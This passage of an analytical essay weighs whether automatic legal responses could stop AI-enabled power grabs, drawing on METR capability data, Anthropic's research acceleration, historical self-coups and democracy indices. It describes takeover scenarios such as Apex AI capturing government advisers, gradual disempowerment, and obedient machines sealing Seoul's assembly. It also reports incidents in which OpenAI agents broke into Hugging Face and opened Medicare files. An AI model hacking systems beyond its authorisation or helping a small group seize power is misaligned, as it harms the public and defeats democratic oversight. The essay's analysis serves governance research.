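The scenario in the same article, however, depends less on infrequent elections than on misinformed voters and officials. A fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. The US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex supplies the council's data analysis and AI advisers. In 2032, the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, but the council's economic models predict disaster and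 the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035, Apex and its partner are strong enough to seize control openly but don't need to. Americans would have voted in three federal elections between the breakthrough and the end of the story, but their information would have come through systems that the companies controlled.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe an even slower process that requires no plot. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of that work, governments depend less on citizens, and citizens lose influence over them. People can lose influence over the economy and culture in the same way, and a loss in one area makes losses in the others harder to resist. Each step may look reasonable to the people who take it, since a company that refuses to automate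 loses business to competitors that automate.

In gradual disempowerment, no single event marks the start of entrenchment or the point of no return. Recognizing it might take twenty years, so saving sixty days of deliberation would hardly matter. The argument from speed therefore hardly applies, even though the outcome could be as hard to reverse as a coup's. A small group might also end up in charge without breaking the law, which makes a legal response harder to justify.

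80,000 Hours also lists reasons power might stay dispersed. An intelligence explosion might never begin, or it might end early enough for laggards to catch up. Commercial competition might give ordinary people access to increasingly capable models. The article concludes that society might adapt successfully but could run out of time.

### How quickly AI systems are improving

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR released revised estimates in January 2026. The older estimate had the horizon doubling every seven months, or growing about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the revision, puts the new rate at about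 tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model and release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
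|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, and it did not consider its June figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust either.

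The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon for anyone planning a power grab. A plan with ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, works only about 11% of the time. An AI agent writing software can usually retry a failed step, but a plotter whose forged order fails may have alerted the people he was trying to deceive. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so performance on them is weak evidence of an AI's ability to bring a police force under control.

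More direct evidence about acceleration comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its researchers had spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has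 risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which may partly explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's September statement. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its former level, slightly less than double. METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released, while an earlier Anthropic figure of 1.7 excluded them.

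The two organisations nevertheless differ in emphasis. METR said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, goes further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she judges that Anthropic has already crossed its formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic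 says it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research could speed up progress further.

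If research went twice as fast, secret loyalties or superhuman hacking might become possible sooner, leaving less time to build early safeguards. A danger that would have been four years away might arrive in two. But we can't infer from this how long a power grab would take once the technology existed, because the leader would still have to get his AI systems into the police command.

The Anthropic figures are also relevant to exclusive access. The Indian Express reports that the most capable systems behind the acceleration were unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. For some months, a few people inside the company had systems that the public, rival companies and most of the government could not examine. Forethought's scenario starts from this situation, though there is no sign that anyone intended to misuse the models.

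### From capable models to working institutions

A better AI model has no effect on a ministry's work until the ministry uses it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful applications and from adopting them. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits, and they expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity, which took decades to benefit factories because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

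Adoption has been much faster in software, where AI tools are most useful and mistakes are relatively easy to fix. Even there, only 47% of the developers who answered Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools daily, about three years after the first widely sold coding assistant appeared. Some large companies have moved further. Alphabet said in 2026 that AI was generating half of Google's new code. Firms in other industries also have to deal with old databases, liability and staff who need retraining, so they are slow to change how they work when models improve.

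Even at Anthropic, AI seems to speed up some tasks much more than it speeds up the whole organisation. In informal polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that the model made them about twelve times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. METR gave the polls very little weight, but a twelvefold gain on some tasks would be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. A tax office is likely to have a larger share of work that AI leaves unchanged than Anthropic, which is full of AI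 specialists who chose their own tools.

The speed of political change also depends on things that have no counterpart in a company. A leader's order takes effect because officials treat it as valid, courts hear cases in a prescribed sequence, and budgets come up once a year. AI can draft an order in seconds, but that doesn't make a judge accept it. Political events can also move quickly without AI. Soldiers, for example, can occupy a parliament in an evening. AI would probably save more time in preparing to seize power and in holding it afterwards than in the seizure itself.

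Slow adoption across an economy offers only limited protection, however. Most firms adopt a tool when they expect it to save money without causing too much trouble. A leader who wants loyal officials can accept a tax office that works badly for a year, and he can order the change from above. He also doesn't need the whole economy to automate, since control of the police, the payment system and the electoral commission might be enough. Competition could push even a cautious army to adopt AI quickly, as Hadshar warned about military procurement, and a crisis would give a leader an excuse to skip the usual checks. Average adoption rates are therefore a poor guide to the fastest case, which is the one an automatic response would have to handle.

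### How long people took to notice

Two incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about the detection lag, since they show how long it took for news of an AI agent's actions to reach someone who could respond. Neither was a power grab, and there is no evidence in either case that a person was directing AI systems to gain political control.

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began and a week after it ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

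The lag was much longer in Australia. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The government learned of it on September 10, 84 days later. Part of that delay may be the time OpenAI took to notify the government after discovering the incident, but the government could not respond until it knew.

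The earlier timing example assumed that responders need 21 days to recognise a power grab, 60 to deliberate and 2 to carry out a decision. The results below replace the 21 days with the lags from these incidents.

| Detection lag | Automatic response finishes | Deliberative response finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days, as at OpenAI | Day 11 | Day 71 |
| 21 days, as assumed earlier | Day 23 | Day 83 |
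| 84 days, as in Australia | Day 86 | Day 146 |

With Australia's lag, an automatic response finishes on day 86, three days later than the deliberative response in the original example. A country in that position would gain more by learning of the problem within three weeks than by eliminating deliberation. With OpenAI's lag, deliberation is by far the largest delay, and an automatic response looks much more attractive.

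The two cases differ partly because OpenAI had the agents' records and could stop the agents itself, while the Australian government had to rely on somebody else to tell it. A legislature or court that is supposed to restrain a head of government would usually be in the Australian government's position, because the executive or its suppliers would hold the records of what the AI systems had done and would have a motive to keep quiet.

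A power grab might be easier to notice than a hacked database. An AI agent can copy a file without anyone outside seeing it, but postponing an election or dismissing hundreds of police commanders attracts immediate attention. Those acts may come late in the plan, though, as the postponement did in the recess example, and a plotter would try to hide the earlier preparations, possibly with AI. Detection lags measured from known incidents also tend to be too short, because they leave out incidents nobody has discovered yet.

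## How quickly past power grabs moved and how quickly institutions answered

The earlier timing examples mostly used invented figures for how long institutions need to recognise a power grab and decide what to do. In past cases, the real figures range from about two hours to sixteen years. These cases also help show whether the institutions that failed were too slow, which is a premise of the argument from speed, or had enough time but lacked something else.

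| Case | Start | First institutional response | Point of no return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | February 27: the parliament building, the Reichstag, burns; a decree suspends civil liberties the next day | March 23: the Reichstag votes, but to hand its powers to the government | March 23 at the latest | Dictatorship until 1945 |
| Peru, 1992 | April 5: President Alberto Fujimori closes Congress | Later in April: members of the closed Congress swear in a rival president | Probably the same night | Fujimori stays until 2000 |
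| Hungary, from 2010 | May 2010: Viktor Orbán takes office with two thirds of the seats | October 2010: the Constitutional Court strikes down a tax law | None, as it turned out | Orbán loses the election of April 2026 |
| United Kingdom, 2019 | August 28: Prime Minister Boris Johnson obtains an order suspending Parliament | September 11: a Scottish appeal court rules against him | None | The Supreme Court voids the suspension on September 24 |
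| Peru, 2022 | December 7, shortly before noon: President Pedro Castillo announces that he is closing Congress | About two hours later: Congress removes him | Not reached | Police arrest him that afternoon |
| South Korea, 2024 | December 3, 10:27 p.m.: President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law | About 1 a.m.: the National Assembly votes to end it | Not reached | Yoon gives way at about 4:30 a.m. |

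### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon declared martial law on live television. The decree that followed banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. But South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members ask him to, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could get into the chamber.

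| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| Minutes later | Soldiers enter the National Election Commission |
| About 11 p.m. | The decree takes effect, and police are closing the Assembly's gates |
| About 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters land special forces in the Assembly's grounds |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| About 12:50 a.m. | The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, opens the session |
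| About 1 a.m. | 190 members vote, all of them to end martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon says on television that he will lift it |

The police let some members through early on. Others climbed the fence, including Woo, who was 67, and the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung, who broadcast his climb online. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes citizens, staff and lawmakers barricading the entrances and struggling with the soldiers. Inside, members shouted at Woo to hurry, but he waited until the motion was formally in order so that nobody could challenge the vote afterwards.

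Many of the soldiers and officers were reluctant. The helicopters carrying special forces arrived about forty minutes late because officers controlling the capital's airspace held back clearance. Had they arrived on time, the special forces would have landed while many members were still outside the Assembly's gates. A colonel who had orders to drag members out told the units behind him to wait at a bridge short of the Assembly. The Constitutional Court later said that members could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that the country's democracy "barely survived".

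The declaration was detected immediately, deliberation took about two and a half hours, and Yoon took another three and a half to comply. However, courts have convicted him of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, so the plan was under way about two months before the public knew of it. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeal court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 in December 2026. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the balloons of rubbish that North Korea had been sending south.

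Removing Yoon took much longer than stopping him. A first impeachment vote on December 7 failed because his party boycotted it, not because lawmakers lacked time. A second vote succeeded a week later and immediately suspended his powers. The suspension let the Constitutional Court take 111 days to decide without leaving him in charge. The court removed him by eight votes to none (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*).

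In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, finding that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly. A ruling on his appeal is due in January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. The Supreme Court has also upheld a seven-year sentence against him, partly for violating his ministers' right to deliberate before the declaration. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called in eleven of them shortly beforehand and, according to several who were there, simply told them what he had decided. The law required deliberation before martial law and allowed it afterwards, but Yoon controlled the earlier check, which was meant to restrain him.

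### Two presidents of Peru

Fujimori and Castillo both faced a hostile Congress, and both announced on television that they were closing it. Their announcements would have set off almost any trigger against self-coups, so the difference in outcome has little to do with detection.

On the night of April 5, 1992, Fujimori closed Peru's Congress with the army's support. Tanks surrounded the building, and soldiers confined opposition leaders to their homes. Polls showed that most Peruvians approved. Later that month, members of the closed Congress swore in his vice president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful head of state, but the army ignored him. Foreign governments pressed Fujimori into holding elections for a new assembly in November, but his supporters won a majority and wrote a constitution that let him run again.

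Castillo had not won over the army. Within about two hours of his speech on December 7, 2022, the armed forces and police had jointly refused to support him, several ministers had resigned, and Congress had removed him by 101 votes to 6. Congress could act quickly partly because it had already scheduled a debate on his removal for that afternoon, so its members were in Lima and the motion was ready. This preparation allowed much of the speed of an automatic response, though members still had to decide whether to remove him.

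Automatically removing Fujimori would have made San Román the lawful president a few weeks sooner, but San Román's problem was that nobody with weapons obeyed him. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Aurel Croissant argues that lawmakers must closely supervise the army and the security services because leaders who stage self-coups often need force or the threat of it.

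### Germany had 24 days

Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks when the Reichstag burned on February 27, 1933. President Hindenburg signed a decree the next day that suspended freedom of speech and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. The police arrested thousands of Communists. On March 23, while Nazi stormtroopers filled the building, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, and only the Social Democrats voted against it.

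The Reichstag did get to decide on the Enabling Act, though Hitler's takeover is often told as a story about speed. That account fits the first day, when the Reichstag Fire Decree appeared before anyone could properly investigate the fire. The Act needed two thirds of the votes, and it received 444. Even if all 81 Communists and all 120 Social Democrats had been present and voted no, it would have passed, because two thirds of the chamber's 647 seats is 432. If the 73 members of the Catholic Centre Party had also voted no, there would have been only 371 yes votes, or 57% of the seats. The Centre's leaders were afraid, and they also believed promises that Hitler had made them.

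If the Reichstag had acted faster, it would have passed the Enabling Act sooner. An automatic response to the Reichstag Fire Decree would have needed someone to carry it out, and the obvious person was President Hindenburg, who had just signed the decree. The Enabling Act was even set to expire after four years, but by then the Reichstag's only members were Nazis and deputies who sat as their guests, and they renewed it.

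### A suspension in Britain and sixteen years in Hungary

The British case was much milder. On August 28, 2019, as the date for leaving the European Union approached, Johnson obtained an order from the Queen to suspend Parliament for about five weeks, until October 14. This wasn't a self-coup in the sense used here, because no court had yet ruled on whether he was exceeding his powers, and he obeyed the ruling when it came. But the case does show how fast a court can work. The Supreme Court heard it over three days and ruled on September 24, five days after the hearing ended and 27 days after the order. All eleven judges found the suspension unlawful because it frustrated Parliament's work without a reasonable justification. Parliament met the next day.

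The Supreme Court's judgment came with three weeks of the suspension left, so it was still useful. Parliament had also used its last days before the suspension to pass a law against leaving the European Union without an agreement. But before the case reached the Supreme Court, the High Court in London had ruled that the matter was political and not for judges, while the Scottish appeal court had ruled the other way. A clause that automatically cancelled "improper" suspensions would have had to settle in advance a question on which senior judges disagreed.

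Hungary's institutions had plenty of time to respond. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in 2010, which the electoral system turned into 68% of the seats, enough to change the constitution. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax that October, parliament took away much of its power over tax and budget laws within three weeks. By April 2011 parliament had passed a new constitution. It also enlarged the Court from eleven judges to fifteen, and Fidesz chose the new ones. Parliament kept meeting throughout, so the opposition could see these changes and speak against them, but it lacked the votes to stop them, and the courts gradually lost the independence to do so.

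In April 2026 Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, gives Tisza 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, with 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. Keystone-SDA's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) reports that without that majority, Magyar could not have replaced Orbán's appointees, and the Constitutional Court could have blocked his reforms. If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, much of Orbán's entrenchment would have outlasted his defeat.

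So Hungary's point of no return, if it had one, wasn't a deadline for action. Orbán had raised the share of seats his opponents needed, and an electoral system that favours the winner then gave them that share. *Ungarn* (Heitzer, 2026) describes how Magyar has since used the same powers to drive Orbán's loyalists from office, up to the state president. Even sympathetic groups such as D-Hub have asked how much latitude he should have.

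### What the larger counts show

A few famous cases can't establish what usually happens. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries each year from 0 to 1 on an index of electoral democracy. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the index to find episodes of autocratization, in which a country becomes substantially less democratic. An episode begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches 0.10. If a substantial recovery begins within five years of the end of the decline, the paper calls the decline and recovery together a turnaround. Argentina's score, for example, fell from 0.49 in 1962 to 0.27 in 1963, after a military coup, and was back at 0.51 in 1964.

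Of the 204 episodes that finished between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) turned around. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s and 70% afterwards. The later figure excludes 40 ongoing episodes, and if none of those turned around it would drop to 37%. Nord and colleagues acknowledge that the five-year limit is arbitrary. The earlier turnarounds also include countries that regained democracy because the Allies drove out a German occupation.

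V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief by Nord and Staffan Lindberg, looks at the 99 episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Roughly 80% ended in the breakdown of democracy, and nine stopped short of it. But 46% of all episodes reversed after a breakdown, on average within about five years of starting. With the possible exception of Bolivia, the brief found no democracy that had recovered its former level after more than ten years of decline. Hungary may now become another exception if its scores recover.

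The brief urges people to act early, meaning within one electoral cycle of four to six years rather than within weeks. Nord and Lindberg also report that legislatures can do very little once autocratization has begun, but that independent courts help. This is a problem for the mildest trigger, the automatic summons, because in a case like Hungary's it would summon a legislature whose majority supports the leader. The finding needs some caution because the data will tend to miss legislatures' quickest successes. If a legislature defeats a power grab overnight, the country's yearly score may not fall far enough for the episode to count.

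Coup datasets record sudden events, but mostly attempts to overthrow a leader. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used list, count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Goldsmith (2024) used eight datasets and his own research to verify 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. An article in Asia Times counts only 46 since 1945, partly because it includes only democratically elected leaders.

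*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, finds that leaders who unlawfully extend their own rule (a self-coup) last longer than leaders installed by coups. That makes it more valuable to stop a self-coup early, although the leaders who attempt one may have been more secure to begin with. The argument about speed depends on how many hours or days a parliament or court took to respond, which none of these totals measure.

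### Was time what they lacked?

Past power grabs support the argument from speed only if institutions failed because they ran out of time, and none of the three successful ones in the table is a clear example. The Reichstag had 24 days but too few members willing to vote no. Peru's Congress in 1992 had no army, and Hungary's opposition lacked the votes and, after a while, the courts. Deciding a week earlier would not have saved any of them unless soldiers, judges or party leaders had also acted differently.

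In the other three cases, ordinary deliberation was fast enough. Two legislatures acted within three hours and a supreme court within a month, so institutions can speed up in at least some cases. But it helped that each leader announced what he was doing and that institutions outside his control were ready to oppose him. If Yoon had spent those months quietly replacing election officials, the Assembly might have spent much longer arguing about what was happening.

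In the earlier model, automation is worthwhile only if executors are more likely to act in time than a deliberating body is, but the two Peruvian cases suggest that these chances rise and fall together. An army that ignores a vote in Congress will probably also ignore an automatic removal. There may be exceptions where soldiers would follow a clear rule but no body can meet to give them an order, and Seoul could have become one.

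Seoul is therefore the best historical evidence for the argument from speed, because deliberation succeeded there with perhaps less than an hour to spare. Six cases are very few, and these are famous partly because they were dramatic and public, so they probably make power grabs look easier to recognise than they are. None of them involved advanced AI. Orbán's campaign used AI-generated propaganda in 2026, which D-Hub judges failed to persuade voters, but that is very different from an AI workforce loyal to one leader.

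### Seoul with machines

If Seoul's soldiers and police had been machines that carried out any order from the president, with everything else unchanged, the helicopters would have landed at about 11:10 p.m., because nobody would have held back their clearance. The gates would have been properly closed, with a guard every few metres along the fence. At 1 a.m. the chamber would have held far fewer than 151 members, too few to end martial law under the constitution.

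GIGA, a German research institute, calls the episode a self-coup and blames the crisis partly on the partisan networks Yoon had built in the security services (GIGA 2025). Even those networks had to work through thousands of people who could hesitate. Obedient machines would have removed that difficulty and given Yoon days or weeks to arrest his opponents instead of six hours. He still might not have kept power, because he would have faced a furious opposition, an independent Constitutional Court, falling markets and an alarmed American ally.

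The members knew about the declaration within minutes and wanted to vote, so their slowness would not have been the problem in this version either. An automatic summons would have sent them to a building they were already trying to enter. If a rule had ended martial law after a few hours without the Assembly's consent, they would not have needed to get there, but the rule would not have stopped machines that obeyed only Yoon. Obedient machines therefore leave much less time to respond and make a purely legal trigger less useful.

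A rule allowing members to vote from elsewhere would have helped more, as would machines that refuse unlawful orders. An order to block the Assembly would have been fairly easy for them to judge. South Korea's constitution allows martial law to affect the powers of the executive and the judiciary, but it doesn't list the legislature's. A machine wouldn't have needed to assess Yoon's motives to refuse to keep members out. The drone flights in October would have been much harder to judge, because their secret purpose was largely what made them criminal.

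Human discretion also sometimes helped Yoon. On January 3, 2025, his presidential guards turned away the investigators who had come to arrest him, and the police succeeded only on a second attempt twelve days later. Automated guards would have let the investigators in on the first day if they were programmed to follow the law, but might never have let them in if they were programmed to obey Yoon.

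## Whether entrenchment can be measured well enough to trigger action

Fujimori, Castillo and Yoon announced their power grabs on television. A trigger meant to catch a leader who acts more quietly needs an earlier indicator, and critics object that people will dispute any such indicator. Political scientists already disagree about indicators of democracy, which they have measured for much longer than anyone has measured AI.

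### Counting facts or asking experts

V-Dem's index of electoral democracy combines facts, such as the share of adults who may vote, with expert ratings of each country. One question asks whether an election was free and fair, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 4. Little and Meng distrust such questions in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Five to ten experts usually answer each one, and they typically differ from the average by almost a full point. V-Dem corrects for experts who are consistently harsh or lenient, but the correction assumes that their standards stay the same over time. If years of gloomy news made all of them stricter at once, scores would fall even if nothing else had changed.

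Little and Meng therefore gathered measures that require little judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election, what share of seats the winners took, whether opposition parties could run, and whether the constitution limited the leader's terms. They scaled twelve measures from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country and year from 1980 to 2020. The world average rose steeply at the end of the Cold War and stayed level or rose slightly after 2000. Over the last decade of that period, the averages from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organisation that also relies on expert judgment, fell modestly.

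Little and Meng reason that leaders restrict the press or pack electoral commissions to win elections, so if more of them were succeeding, ruling parties ought to be losing less often. But ruling parties have lost at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Either the experts' standards have shifted or leaders have turned to subtler methods, and Little and Meng think the first explains at least part of the gap between the experts' ratings and election results. They concede they cannot rule out a decline that only human judgment can detect, and accept that democracy has eroded in Hungary and Venezuela.

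In a reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other V-Dem researchers argue that election results are the wrong place to look. In countries that have declined, the ratings for censorship and repression of civil society are among those that fall most often, while ratings for vote buying and electoral administration rarely do. They also looked for signs that the experts who supply the ratings had become more pessimistic. V-Dem lets experts revise their old ratings, so more pessimistic experts should have marked countries down. Fewer than 1.4% of them changed any of the ratings that feed the index from 2019 onwards, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. Shared pessimism should also have lowered scores in nearly every country, but between 2012 and 2022 scores clearly fell in only 32 countries, clearly rose in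 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100.

Knutsen and colleagues add that counting requires judgment too. In the election dataset behind several of Little and Meng's measures, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% of the time on one question. But Knutsen and colleagues admit they cannot entirely rule out a bias shared among raters, and that V-Dem's statistical model probably could not correct for one if all of a country's raters became stricter together.

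In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng accept that their measures capture only part of democracy. They point out that none of their critics disputes the finding about elections. They still want to know why leaders who weaken people's rights don't stay in power longer.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later tested the pessimism theory more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated their own country 0.31 and the second group 0.35, a difference that could easily be chance. The first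 group also rated the development of local restaurants lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71, and that difference was statistically significant.

Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their pessimism about the world from affecting their judgments of their own subject. The result is reassuring but limited, because the margin of error for democracy is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants, and a question asked a minute earlier is a poor test of what a decade of headlines might do. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reaches a similar conclusion from surveys of specialists on American democracy, finding that those who comment publicly on the subject on Twitter are no more pessimistic than the rest.

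### If either measure had been a trigger

The two sides mostly disagree about the world average, but a trigger has to rely on a single country's score. Knutsen and colleagues found that Little and Meng's index gives China a perfect 1.00 for every year from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, when V-Dem's index gave it 0.10. Only four of the twelve measures were available for China, and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey's highest score, 0.95, is for 1980, the year its army seized power. This may be partly because several measures carry over the results of the last election, which a coup doesn't change.

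Suppose a law had recalled the legislature whenever a country's score on this index fell by 0.10 in a year. Turkey's score for 1981, which fell to 0.80, would have triggered the recall, but the junta was already ruling by decree. China's score for 2018 would also have triggered it, because the removal of presidential term limits cut the score to 0.75. That alarm would have been correct, but the index had just rated China a perfect democracy. Little and Meng would rightly object to this use of their work, since they warned in both articles that the index summarises global trends and that treating it as a democracy score leads to nonsensical results.

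V-Dem's index handles both countries much better, rating China low throughout and showing Turkey's gradual decline under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. But a gradual decline is hard to detect early. Knutsen and colleagues find it hard to see any global trend in one-year changes, whereas ten-year changes show much more decline. A trigger that required a statistically clear ten-year fall would have fired in 32 countries by 2022. Judging by V-Dem's policy brief on recoveries, many of those alarms would have come too late. A trigger based on one-year changes would fire sooner, but random variation would set it off more often. Neither trigger would help in the recess case, which is over in six weeks, because V-Dem scores countries by the year.

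Using expert ratings as a trigger might also change the ratings. The tests for bias involved experts whose answers had no direct legal effect. If a low rating could trigger the recall of a legislature, a government's opponents would have reason to lobby the experts, and the government would have reason to threaten them. Most of V-Dem's experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate.

### Measures of power over AI

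The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track how AI shifts power between technology companies, governments, universities and the public. It treats power as a relation between two parties, so it would assess a company's power over universities separately from its power over governments. For each pair, the index would record one party's resources, how it uses them, which of the other party's actions it can influence and how strongly, and what each side gives up as a result. For instance, a company might use its money to fund university research and thereby influence which topics the university studies.

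The index does not exist yet. Its designers have worked out the concept, the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building such indices, and they suggest that experts choose the indicators over repeated rounds of questions. They don't specify a correct balance of power, and they warn against reducing power to a single number. This is sensible for research, but a trigger needs a definite condition. The current outline would also miss the recess case, because it puts the head of government and the legislature he sidelines in the same group, "government". A later version could separate them.

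Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration requires that a few actors acquire power and lastingly disempower a majority. The acquisition of power is the easiest part to measure. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A trigger set to fire when three companies hold 60% of that capacity would already be active, though few people would say that a power grab is under way.

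Disempowerment depends on what companies actually do to people, and market shares show only what they could do. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even against resistance. Open resistance is visible, but one form of disempowerment they describe is control over what people know and believe. People may not resist if a company's AI has persuaded them that nothing is wrong.

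Experts also disagree about thresholds for AI systems themselves. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. The results appear in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The survey covered risks from advanced AI in general, so it provides little evidence about political power. Participants mostly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also agreed that companies might understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

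Participants in Schuett and colleagues' study disagreed about basing thresholds on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Some liked it because it is easy to measure and outsiders can check it, while others thought that developers could game it and that progress would soon make any fixed figure ineffective. They widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, but it could still be used to trigger an inspection. Most participants wanted companies to disclose when a system crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else companies should do. Schuett and colleagues caution that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, though some participants raised doubts anyway.

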